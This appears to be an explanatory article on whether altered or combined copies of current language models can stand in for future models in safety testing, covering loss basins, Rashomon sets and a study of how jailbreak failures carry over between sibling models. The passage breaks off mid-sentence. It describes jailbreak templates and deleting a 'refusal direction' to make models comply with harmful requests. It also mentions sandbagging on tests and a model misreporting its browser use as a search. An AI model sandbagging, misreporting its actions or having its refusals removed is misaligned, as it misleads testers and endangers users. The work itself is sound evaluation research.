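# Can altered or combined copies of today's AI models stand in for future models in safety tests?

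## What a stand-in for a future model is, and what it would have to predict

In AI safety testing, a stand-in is a model or group of models that testers examine to predict how another, untested model will behave. Developers usually make stand-ins from a language model they already have. They add small random numbers to its weights, train it a little further, exaggerate a change that training made to it, or combine it with other models. They then treat the results as a sample of possible future models.

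Stand-ins are appealing because decisions about the model that worries people most are often due before that model exists to be tested. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. At that point the model is unfinished. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had cited preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own rules class as critical. A developer that signs the European Union's voluntary code of practice for advanced models also commits to estimating when it will have a model that exceeds the highest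 risk tier any of its existing models has reached, and to justifying that estimate, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Developers already use other models to help assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its risk assessments. Deliberately altering those models is a further step that needs its own evidence.

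### How a model comes to be

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights, usually billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand, determine how it does this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." So developers find out how a model behaves mostly by running it.

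Training has two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually to make the model better at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. One complete pretraining is called a pretraining run, and it produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using a much smaller set of example conversations and preferred answers, until the model does both. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training.

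Pretraining and post-training both involve random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, worked with 150 small models of about a billion weights each. In their set-up, the pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, and the post-training seed fixes only the order of the training examples. Changing either seed produces different weights from the same recipe.

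### Ways of making a stand-in

Write θ for the full list of weights in a checkpoint. A noised copy has the weights

θ′ = θ + σε,

where ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The number σ sets the size of the disturbance. With σ = 0.001, a weight of 0.0200 that happens to draw 1.3 becomes 0.0213. Fresh draws of ε give as many copies as a tester wants, with no training at all. If σ is tiny the copies answer almost exactly as the original does, and if it is large they produce nonsense.

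A tester makes a fine-tuned copy by briefly training the model further on data they pick. The copy's weights also move away from θ, but the data determines the direction.

An extrapolated copy extends a change that training has already made. Given an earlier checkpoint θ₁ and a later one θ₂, its weights are θ₂ + α(θ₂ − θ₁) for some positive α. With α = 0.5, the weights move past θ₂ by half the distance between the two checkpoints, in the same direction. A related method leaves the weights unchanged and exaggerates the difference between the two checkpoints' next-token predictions.

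An ensemble is several models used together. Testers can combine the models' outputs by voting or averaging, or they can run every model on the same prompts and compare the failures.

Each recipe is based on a different guess about how the next model will differ from this one. With noise, the guess is that no direction of change is more likely than any other. Fine-tuning depends on the tester having a fair idea of what the developer will train on next, and extrapolation depends on the next round of training changing the model in the same direction as the last. An ensemble of existing models is a sensible sample only if the new model will resemble them about as much as they resemble one another. Any of these guesses could be badly wrong for a given model, so each recipe needs to be tested separately.

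### Four targets, from near to far

"Future model" covers several quite different things, and a stand-in might predict one of them well and be useless for another.

The nearest target for prediction is hidden behaviour of the same checkpoint, meaning things the model would do that ordinary tests miss. Some failures stay hidden because they are rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, mentions a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one case. Other failures may stay hidden because the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test. In both cases the model already exists and the tester has its weights, so the stand-in only has to bring out behaviour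 that is already there.

The next kind of model is a post-training sibling, which is built on the same base model with a different post-training seed. This is the mildest case of new post-training, since a developer who revises a model will usually change the examples or the method as well as the order of the examples. In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the official text of the European code, one "model" may have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes, but the word means a single version wherever the code compares two models. A test result for one version therefore does not automatically apply to its sibling.

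A retrained sibling comes from a separate pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same post-training. Developers have little commercial reason to make one, and it is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models, differing only in their initial weights, at about 15,000 hours of A100 chip time each. Those models had 7 billion weights, which is small compared with leading models. Retrained siblings are useful as a control because their data, training method and size are the same, so any differences between them are due to chance. Chang and colleagues found that retrained siblings agree noticeably less than post-training siblings do on which prompts make them fail. A successor will differ from the current model by that much chance variation plus everything the developer changed on purpose, so a method that can't predict which prompts make a retrained sibling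 fail is unlikely to predict which ones make a successor fail.

People usually have in mind a stand-in for the successor, the next model the developer releases, which is the hardest target. A successor normally brings new data, new methods or greater scale, and often all three. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a new model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw failures that none of the existing pre-deployment tests had captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. A stand-in made from an older, less persistent model would have had to show that kind of failure before anyone had seen it.

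The forum post *AIs at the current capability level may be important* addresses the general objection that today's models are so much less capable than the dangerous ones that studying them now is worth much less than studying their successors later. The post grants that this is mostly right but gives two reasons to work on current models anyway. First, the strongest models that developers can trust not to plot against them may be no more capable than today's. Second, computing power may be so scarce that researchers run many safety experiments on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Both are good reasons to experiment on models of today's strength, but neither is evidence that such a model fails in the same situations as its successor.

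European rules let one model's assessment count towards another's, within narrow limits. Under the code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed reference model if the developer foresees no materially different risk scenario, the new model's benchmark scores are no higher (apart from negligible increases), and the developer knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk. A successor is normally more capable than the model before it, so most successors would fail the condition on scores.

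With four possible targets, researchers can easily prove something about one and claim it about another. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), proposes asking of any claim about an AI system what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. If someone shows that noised copies reveal a hidden ability in the checkpoint they came from, the result may be sound and useful, but it leaves open whether noised copies resemble the developer's next model.

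### Rate, profile, and failures nobody has listed

A stand-in would have to predict how often a future model fails. To measure this, a tester gives a model a set of prompts, collects several responses to each, and records the share of each prompt's responses that fail, for instance by helping with a harmful request. The list of those shares is the failure profile, and their average is the failure rate. Chang and colleagues built their profiles this way from 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals), with 20 responses to each.

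Two models can have the same rate and fail in different places. The figures below are invented.

| Prompt | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request inside a role-play | 90% | 10% |
| Request in a rare language | 10% | 90% |
| Claim of a medical emergency | 80% | 20% |
| Request split over two messages | 20% | 80% |
| Plain request | 0% | 0% |
| **Failure rate** | **40%** | **40%** |

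Someone who tested only model A and then built a filter to catch role-plays and false emergencies would stop 85% of A's failures on these prompts, but only 15% of B's. A's failure rate predicts B's exactly, but A is a misleading guide to what needs fixing in B, since the correlation between the two profiles is about −0.43.

Two models can also have similar profiles but different failure rates. If a model C failed exactly half as often as A on every prompt, their profiles would correlate perfectly, but A's failure rate would be 40% and C's would be 20%. A high correlation between a stand-in and its target therefore doesn't establish the target's failure rate, and a study that reports only one of the two measures is an incomplete test of the stand-in.

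Rate and profile also seem to have different causes. In the models that Chang and colleagues compared, the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed (with a wide interval, from 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%. Yet the data had little influence on which prompts caused the failures. It may well be possible, then, to forecast a new model's failure rate from its data without knowing which prompts will make it fail.

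The profile leaves out failures that nobody has written a prompt or scoring rule for. Williams and colleagues describe one that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which they call "calculator hacking," in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as though it had run a search. To catch such a failure before release, a person or an automated auditor has to look through the model's responses for anything odd. A stand-in could help only if it showed the new failure itself early enough for the auditor to notice.

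The same team scores its own forecasts on whether the list of failures was complete, whether each known failure became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rate came to the real one. Predicting only the direction of change is less informative than predicting a rate, but it is enough for some decisions. For example, a developer choosing between two training datasets may only need to know which one makes failures more common.

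### The bar: the current model, unaltered

A developer who has tested the current model can already forecast that the next one will behave the same way. A stand-in is useful only if it predicts better than that. For a failure rate, let *t* be the future model's rate, *b* the current model's and *s* the stand-in's. The stand-in predicts better if |*s* − *t*| is smaller than |*b* − *t*| on average over many cases, since a single success could be luck. For a profile, the same comparison is made prompt by prompt. Noised copies may agree quite well with a new model on which prompts cause trouble, but if the unaltered original agrees just as well, the noise has added nothing. For unlisted failures, the current model's known results predict nothing new, so they seem easier to beat, but false alarms also count, because a stand-in that is damaged enough will fail in many ways that no real model would.

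The previous-rate baseline, as Williams and colleagues call it, assumes that a new model will fail as often as the previous one. This forecast is harder to beat than it sounds. Their own method replays real past conversations with the new model answering. For GPT-5.4, it beat the baseline on 11 of 20 kinds of failure but not on average, partly because many rates had barely changed since the previous model. Their method also used the finished model, whereas a stand-in by definition has to predict without it.

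Researchers do not always apply this standard. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a way to predict, before any fine-tuning, how a set of training data will change a model's behaviour, and reports that it clearly beats a random baseline. In one test, Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was fine-tuned on harmless instruction-following data with no safety content. Its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method's forecast was 52.10%, an error of 7.25 percentage points, while assuming no change would have given an error of 4.10. With a second dataset, which included discussion of safety, the true rate was 41.85% and the forecast 47.25%, so the old rate was again the closer guess. Both forecasts did correctly predict an increase, which an assumption of no change cannot do, so a developer could have used them as a warning that harmless-looking data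 would make the model less safe.

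## Why noised copies resemble the original more than a retrained model does

A noised copy can predict a future model's behavior better than the unaltered model only if it differs from the unaltered model in roughly the way a new model would. In image classifiers, noised copies mostly don't. Random noise can change the weights a lot while leaving nearly all the answers the same, whereas retraining from new random weights changes many individual answers even when the overall score is the same. The evidence for language models is more limited and fragmentary.

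### Loss basins

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. Researchers often picture each possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground there. A loss basin is a stretch of low ground where neighbouring models perform about equally well. Training starts at a random place and moves downhill into one basin.

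Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how wide these basins are. They added increasing amounts of random noise to three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and scored the noised models on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores held steady up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score unchanged at a noise level of σ = 0.01. Basins were wider in larger models and widened as pretraining went on.

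The number of dimensions explains much of the resemblance between noised copies and the original. Noise of size σ moves a model with d weights a total distance of about σ√d, which for 7 billion weights and σ = 0.01 is about 840. But that distance is spread over all directions, so the model typically moves only about 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance. If few directions are harmful, random noise barely moves the model along them. Harmful directions do exist. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst one and moved the weights that way, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

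Copies inside a basin often structured their answers differently from the original while still reaching the right result, so noise changes what a model writes but has little effect on its benchmark score. The basin's flat floor appeared mainly on benchmarks that mark each written answer right or wrong. With a score that uses token probabilities, the landscape was smooth. Chen and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong marking does not fully explain the floor, and suggest that training's tendency to settle in flatter regions also contributes.

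A new pretraining run starts from different random weights, and nothing pulls it towards the first run's basin. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared image classifiers trained from different random weights and found that their lists of weights were essentially at right angles, as two unrelated random lists would be. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested for a shared basin by randomly blending the weights of five independently trained networks that sorted images into 100 classes (the CIFAR-100 dataset). If θ₁ and θ₂ lie in the same basin, any blend λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ between 0 and 1, should score about as well as the two do on average. The networks averaged 73% accuracy, and the blends scored 68 percentage points lower.

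Early training determines which basin a run ends in. Lion and colleagues build on a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that copies of a partly trained network all end in the same basin, even when researchers finish training them with the data in different orders. This sometimes holds for copies made after only a few passes through the data.

Distance between two networks' weights proves little by itself. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the order of a network's weights but not its behaviour, so two distant basins might hold the same model in different arrangements. Some researchers conjecture that this explains why sufficiently wide networks end up in separate basins. Lion and colleagues tried reordering the neurons of their five networks to bring them all into one basin, but blending them still caused a 41-point drop. Their method may have missed a better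 ordering, so the conjecture remains open. Because testers care about behaviour, they have to compare predictions rather than weights.

### Comparing predictions

The idea that local noise is a poor substitute for retraining comes largely from Fort and colleagues, who were studying ensembles rather than safety tests. They asked why ensembles of independently trained networks outperform methods that use less compute by sampling many versions of one network. They measured disagreement as the share of test images to which two networks assign different labels. Checkpoints from a single training run largely agreed, while networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, despite similar accuracy.

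They then built new networks around a finished one, with weights θ₀, in four ways. The simplest moves the weights in a random direction v to θ₀ + tv, for various values of t, which produces noised copies. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units. The diagonal Gaussian method draws a new value for each weight from a bell curve whose width matches how much that weight varied late in training. The low-rank Gaussian method adds noise only along the few directions in which the weights as a whole moved most during that period.

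A damaged copy will disagree with the original simply because it makes more mistakes. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy, a, against its disagreement with the original divided by its error rate, 1 − a. They call the result the diversity–accuracy plane. It has two reference curves. The lower one describes a copy that is just the original with some labels changed at random. With C classes and an original of accuracy a*, that copy disagrees on a share of images equal to

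d = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (Ca* − 1).

The upper curve describes a network whose mistakes have nothing to do with the original's:

d = (1 − a*)a + (1 − a)a* + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

With ten classes and an original that is 90% accurate, a copy that random changes have reduced to 85% accuracy disagrees with the original on 5.6% of images, while an unrelated network with 85% accuracy disagrees on 23.3%. If both are 90% accurate, the figures are 0% and 18.9%. A copy altered this way can disagree more with the original only by becoming less accurate.

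Independently trained networks combined accuracy with disagreement better than samples from any of the four methods, though they too fell short of the upper curve. Their advantage over the samples was larger on harder tasks and in more powerful networks, which is discouraging for the use of noised copies of a frontier model.

Fort and colleagues also compared groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. They showed the networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. The figures below measure how far the five networks' predicted probabilities lie from their average (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). Zero means identical predictions.

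| How the five networks were made | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one network | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Random noise produced about 40% of the spread of independent training. Fitting the noise to the last stretch of training reduced the spread, to only 9% with the diagonal version. Some of the 40% may come from damage to the networks, since the team accepted random samples with accuracy as low as 65% from a type of network that normally scores about 71%.

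### How much variety one basin can hold

Noise around a finished model is only one way to search a basin, and Lion and colleagues looked for better ones. They trained a network partway, made five copies, and finished each with a different data order, so that all five stayed in one basin. In a second version they also trained each copy to imitate the outputs of a network from a different basin, a technique called distillation. The CIFAR-100 results, in per cent, were:

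| Ensemble of five networks | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 73.44 | 78.15 | 4.71 |
| One basin | 73.53 | 75.92 | 2.39 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.33 | 77.56 | 2.23 |

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin can contain an ensemble almost as good as one drawn from several basins, at least for this type of network. They say this is less clear for transformers, the family of networks that includes language models.

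Their conclusion is about accuracy, but a stand-in needs variety. Combining networks helps because they make different mistakes, so the gain from combining them roughly indicates how different they are. Distillation did not increase this gain. The distilled ensemble did better because its individual members were better, and the same was true on a harder dataset, Tiny ImageNet, where the gains were 7.49, 4.03 and 3.92 points. Distillation also requires existing networks from the other basins, so it doesn't save a developer from retraining.

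### Sampling the models that are nearly as good

Statisticians have come at the same problem from another side. Suppose the best model found has weights θ* and loss L(θ*). The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is at most slightly higher:

R(ε) = {θ : L(θ) ≤ L(θ*) + ε}.

A model belongs to the Rashomon set if its loss is within a tolerance ε of the best loss. If the best loss is 0.300 and ε is 0.010, the set contains every model with a loss up to 0.310. The name comes from the "Rashomon effect", a term the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for cases in which several models fit the data equally well but explain it differently. When models in the set give conflicting answers to the same case, researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

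Two common measures of disagreement among near-equal models can give very different values. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model disagrees with it. If ten models each reverse the reference model's decision for two of 100 loan applicants, with no applicant in common, ambiguity is 20% and discrepancy is 2%.

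Nobody can list every member of the Rashomon set for a neural network, so researchers sample it. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu et al., 2024) compares three ways to do this.

Retraining is the most direct method. The researcher trains a network from a new seed and discards it if its loss exceeds the tolerance.

Adversarial weight perturbation starts from the finished network and adjusts its weights step by step to raise the score of one possible answer to one test case. It stops when the loss reaches the limit. The researcher repeats this for every answer to every case, so 1,000 cases with two possible answers each need 2,000 searches.

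Dropout needs no further training. It either switches off a random share of the trained network's units or multiplies each unit's signal by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α. The second version is similar to a noised copy, since both apply random noise around one checkpoint. In either case, the researcher keeps the results within the tolerance.

On six small datasets, including credit applications and mammograms, dropout usually revealed more disagreement than retraining at the same tolerance, and ran 29 to 306 times faster. Adversarial weight perturbation revealed the most disagreement but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout. Dropout's lead over retraining may be partly due to its larger sample of models, because many retrained networks missed the tolerance. On the credit data, with a tolerance of ε = 0.004, fewer than 3% of retrained networks qualified, compared with 72% of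 the networks made with Gaussian dropout.

With larger image classifiers the ranking reversed, and retraining found more varied models than dropout on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Hsu and colleagues give the same reason as Fort's team: a large network's loss has many separate low points, and dropout explores only the area around one of them. Dropout was still much faster. On CIFAR-100, a retrained network took over an hour, about 3,000 times as long as the 1.3 seconds for a dropout copy. With the total held at 100 models, measured disagreement rose when the researchers built the dropout copies around several retrained networks instead of one. A developer who can retrain a few siblings could likewise make noised copies of each.

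A finite sample of models tends to underestimate disagreement. Ambiguity and discrepancy both depend on the most extreme member of the set, so adding a model to the sample can raise them but never lower them. Suppose 1% of all near-equal models fail on a prompt. A random sample of 100 models has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of containing none of them. Sampling more models fixes this only if they come from the whole set. If every model that fails on the prompt lies in another basin, no number of noised copies of one checkpoint will reveal the failure.

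Keeping copies that are too damaged causes the opposite error. On the credit data, including Gaussian dropout copies outside the tolerance made the measured variance of the scores about four times too large. Anyone who adds noise to a language model for a safety test should therefore check each copy's ordinary performance before counting its failures.

The size of the set doesn't show how varied it is either. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern within each pool. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more. Varying the data order or the dropout pattern generally gave larger sets of more similar networks.

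### What carries over to language models

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extended dropout sampling to text classifiers in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They took models that imitate another model's answers and made 5,000 dropout copies at each of ten noise levels, for census data, medical images and the sentiment of texts. In one census task, predicting whether people had moved house, no single copy differed much from the reference at low noise (discrepancy was close to zero), yet 40% to 100% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one copy (ambiguity). A large enough panel of noised copies may well produce a failure on almost any prompt, so a tester would need to count how many copies fail, not just check whether one does.

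For language models trained from scratch, the order of the data seems to matter at least as much as the starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, in models with 300 million weights, changing either one alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and changing data order gave slightly more than changing starting weights. Fort's team had found that starting weights were the stronger source of variety in image classifiers.

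Models built from the same pretrained model can still give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different seeds, and finds that the seed causes substantial variation in both individual predictions and overall scores. Models post-trained separately from the same base can therefore differ in ways that matter to a tester.

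Scale may narrow the gap between retrained models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much next-token predictions differed between models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and then slowly drew together again. Larger models drew together faster, and the smallest never did. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found training to be highly consistent across 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million weights, apart from a few outliers. If the trend continues, a retrained sibling of a very large model might be so close to the original that noised copies would miss less of the variety among retrained models. In image classifiers, by contrast, the gap grew with the power of the network.

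The two findings are hard to compare because none of these language-model studies tested noised copies and retrained models on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues varied only the noise, while the seed studies varied only the training. Average agreement on the next token may also hide the differences a tester is looking for, since two models could agree on nearly every token even though one refuses a request and the other complies. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models converge less reliably on rare words and content words than on common words and grammatical words such as "the". Chang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had compared how models refuse within one training run, or across models of different sizes and families, but never across separate runs of the same data recipe.

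## How far failures carry over between models trained in the same way

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues measured how much the jailbreaks that work on one model overlap with those that work on its siblings. They tested both post-training siblings, which share a base model, and retrained siblings, which share training data but come from separate pretraining runs. The results provide a baseline for stand-ins because they show how well an unaltered model already predicts its siblings' failures.

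### How the experiment worked

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection with three 100-billion-token pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text together with the choices of how to filter, deduplicate and mix it. Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the 75 base models twice to make their 150 models. They followed an open method called Tülu 3, first fine-tuning on example conversations, about an eighth of which were safety data, and then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They left out reinforcement learning because the stages they would have copied add no safety data.

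The researchers used another model, WildGuard, to classify each of a model's 20 answers to a prompt as a refusal or not. They counted any coherent non-refusal as a failure, so a model can "fail" on a prompt without giving the user anything useful.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt works, so even two identical models would seem to disagree a little. To correct for this, the researchers compared the profile from each model's odd-numbered answers with the profile from its even-numbered ones. That comparison, scaled up to 20 answers, gives the model's reliability ρ. They then divided the observed correlation r between models a and b by the highest value that sampling noise would allow:

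corrected r = r / √(ρₐρ_b).

In twelve models built from one data recipe, reliability was about 0.945. Correcting for this reliability raises the observed correlation between post-training siblings from 0.930 to 0.984, and the correlation between retrained siblings from 0.767 to 0.811.

### Which prompts cause the failures

The table below gives averages over all 25 recipes. A reliable jailbreak is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. The last column shows the second model's failure rate as a share of the first model's, measured on the tenth of prompts that worked best on the first model.

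| Pair of models | Correlation of profiles | Reliable jailbreak stays reliable | Failures on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training siblings | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Retrained siblings | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Different pretraining data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The same order appeared in all 25 recipes. The two groups of siblings did not overlap. The least similar post-training siblings correlated at 0.966, and the most similar retrained siblings at 0.857. Squaring the average correlations shows that one model's profile accounts for about 97% of the variation in a post-training sibling's profile, but only about 66% in a retrained sibling's.

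Part of that 66% is easy to predict. Nearly all models refuse blunt requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks, so any two profiles agree to some extent. Chang and colleagues removed this shared part using 1,212 prompts that each put one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 attack templates (reusable wrapper texts). They estimated how strong each template was overall and how hard each request was to refuse, and subtracted both. The remainder showed whether a particular template worked unusually well or badly on a particular request. Post-training siblings still correlated at 0.946 on this remainder, but retrained siblings at only 0.421. A stand-in could score quite well on a retrained sibling by finding attacks that work on almost everything, which a tester could get from a published list.

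Many prompts have success rates close to the 90% threshold, and chance variation in 20 answers can move them across it. This helps explain why the carry-over figure for post-training siblings is only 75.0% despite a correlation of 0.984. Complete reversals, in which a prompt works at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other, occurred once in 240,825 comparisons of post-training siblings and about once in 480 comparisons of retrained siblings. A jailbreak that is reliable on one model usually still works on a retrained sibling, though often less reliably.

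Rankings of attacks carry over much less well. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its sibling in 67% of pairs when the sibling differed only in post-training, but in only 27% when it was retrained. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on 2.2% of post-training siblings and 25.3% of retrained ones. If a developer used the current model to decide which attack to defend against first, their choice would not be the most effective attack against a retrained sibling about three times in four.

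WildGuard, the judge, often labels answers as failures when they are not. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers from the 150 models by hand and counted about 30% as failures, where WildGuard had counted 55%. WildGuard missed very few real failures, but only about half of those it reported were real. These errors could distort the comparison, because post-training siblings often write almost identical answers, and the same mistake on both would make them look more alike. The researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing WildGuard's labels or which model had written each answer. By their labels, the correlation between post-training siblings exceeded that between retrained siblings by 0.156, compared with 0.203 by WildGuard's labels, with neither figure corrected for sampling noise. WildGuard's errors evidently don't explain the whole gap, but the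 size of the gap is uncertain because the interval around the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

Model size is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to frontier models. The gap between the two kinds of sibling was 0.204 in models with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. The smaller gap at a billion would fit the earlier finding by Fehlauer's team that larger models converge faster across seeds. But the small models also failed on most prompts, which leaves less variation in their profiles and can lower the correlation between them. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all three are tiny by current standards.

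### Why repeating a run exactly still gives a different model

Chang and colleagues retrained one of the DataDecide runs twice with its original seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. After post-training, the new models correlated with the original's models, and with each other, at 0.844 on average. Ordinary retrained siblings from the same recipe correlated at 0.814 and post-training siblings at 0.985, so keeping the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between the two.

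The chips that train these models do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a short test, runs with the same seed already differed by about 2.5 parts per million after one training step. By the end of a full run, the first repeat had moved 94% as far from the original as a run with an unrelated seed. The researchers also trained one model that shared only starting weights with a given run and another that shared only data order. Neither raised the correlation detectably. Pairs that shared one of the two averaged 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

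Post-training did not amplify small differences in this way. When the researchers post-trained a base model again with the same seed, changing only how the chips divided the work, the new profile correlated with the old one at 0.9999. So a disturbance of a few parts per million at the start of pretraining can produce a different model, but rounding differences during post-training have almost no effect on behaviour. Noise added to a finished checkpoint has no later training to amplify it, which is another reason, besides the breadth of loss basins, to expect noised copies to stay close to the original.

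The researchers also compared the models' internals across runs. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", and deleting that direction from the model makes it far more likely to comply with harmful requests. The refusal directions of post-training siblings were almost the same (a cosine of 0.947, where 1 means identical), while those of retrained siblings were at right angles. Deleting one run's direction from another run's model did almost nothing. After the researchers rotated the direction to fit the second model's activations, deleting it raised compliance about 90% as much as deleting the model's own direction. Separate runs seem to produce similar refusal mechanisms but arrange them differently, although the researchers do not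 conclude that the rotated direction and the model's own are the same.

The strength of this refusal signal on each prompt helps explain the profiles. In three pairs of retrained siblings, the researchers adjusted one model's signal, prompt by prompt, to match the other's. This closed 48% of the gap between the typical agreement of retrained siblings and that of post-training siblings. When they assigned the same strengths to the wrong prompts, the two profiles became less similar.

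### Why data affects the rate more than the profile

Pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in how often these models failed, yet it made little difference to which prompts broke them. A simple sum shows how both can be true. Write a model's failure share on prompt p as

f(p) = d(p) + s + e(p),

where d(p) is how well the prompt works on models in general, s is a shift that applies to every prompt, and e(p) is the model's own quirk on that prompt. Averaging over 3,212 prompts cancels most of the quirks, so differences in the failure rate mainly reflect s. Correlation ignores s, because adding the same amount to every entry of a profile leaves the correlation unchanged, so only the quirks lower it. On this account the choice of data mostly changes s, while a new pretraining run changes both s and the quirks.

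The claim about profiles held with both judges, but the claim about rates is less secure. With the second judge, Qwen3Guard, the data's share of the variation in rates fell to 23% and the pretraining run's share rose to 49%. Chang and colleagues therefore do not claim to know whether the data or the pretraining run matters more for the rate on jailbreak prompts.

Unusual data can change the profile too. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. When models were retrained on this recipe, their profiles correlated with each other at 0.794, but with those from other recipes at 0.647. All 25 recipes also draw on a handful of public text collections, so the average correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different data is probably higher than it would be for a successor. The study's nearest equivalent to a successor is OLMo 2 1B, a released model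 of the same size from the research institute Ai2. It had almost the same post-training but about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 100 billion. Its profile correlated with those of the 150 models at 0.636 on average.

Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can also misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated prompts.

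### More copies or more runs

A developer with a limited budget could test many copies from one pretraining run or a few copies from several. For the average failure rate of a data recipe, suppose the developer has k runs and post-trains each one m times with different seeds. The variance of the resulting estimate is

V = (V_run + V_post/m) / k,

where V_run is the variance between pretraining runs and V_post is the variance between post-training seeds. On the judge's scale, Chang and colleagues put the standard deviation at 2.7 points between runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. A single model therefore misses its recipe's average by about √(2.7² + 2.1²), or 3.4 points (3.44 before rounding). The recipes' own averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so comparing two recipes through one model each is unreliable. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the result contradicted the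 ranking based on all six models per recipe.

Increasing m, the number of post-training siblings per run, reduces only V_post. Even with unlimited siblings from one run, the error does not fall below 2.7 points, whereas three runs with one model each reduce it to about 2.0. Two runs with one model each also give a lower error than one run with four models (2.43 versus 2.93 points), although the intervals overlap.

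Developers usually care about one particular future model, and that model will deviate from its recipe's average too. To forecast the rate of a single new retrained sibling, add V_run + V_post to V before taking the square root. A similar calculation works for profiles. If all profiles are equally spread out and retrained siblings correlate at r, the average profile of n retrained siblings correlates with that of a new one at

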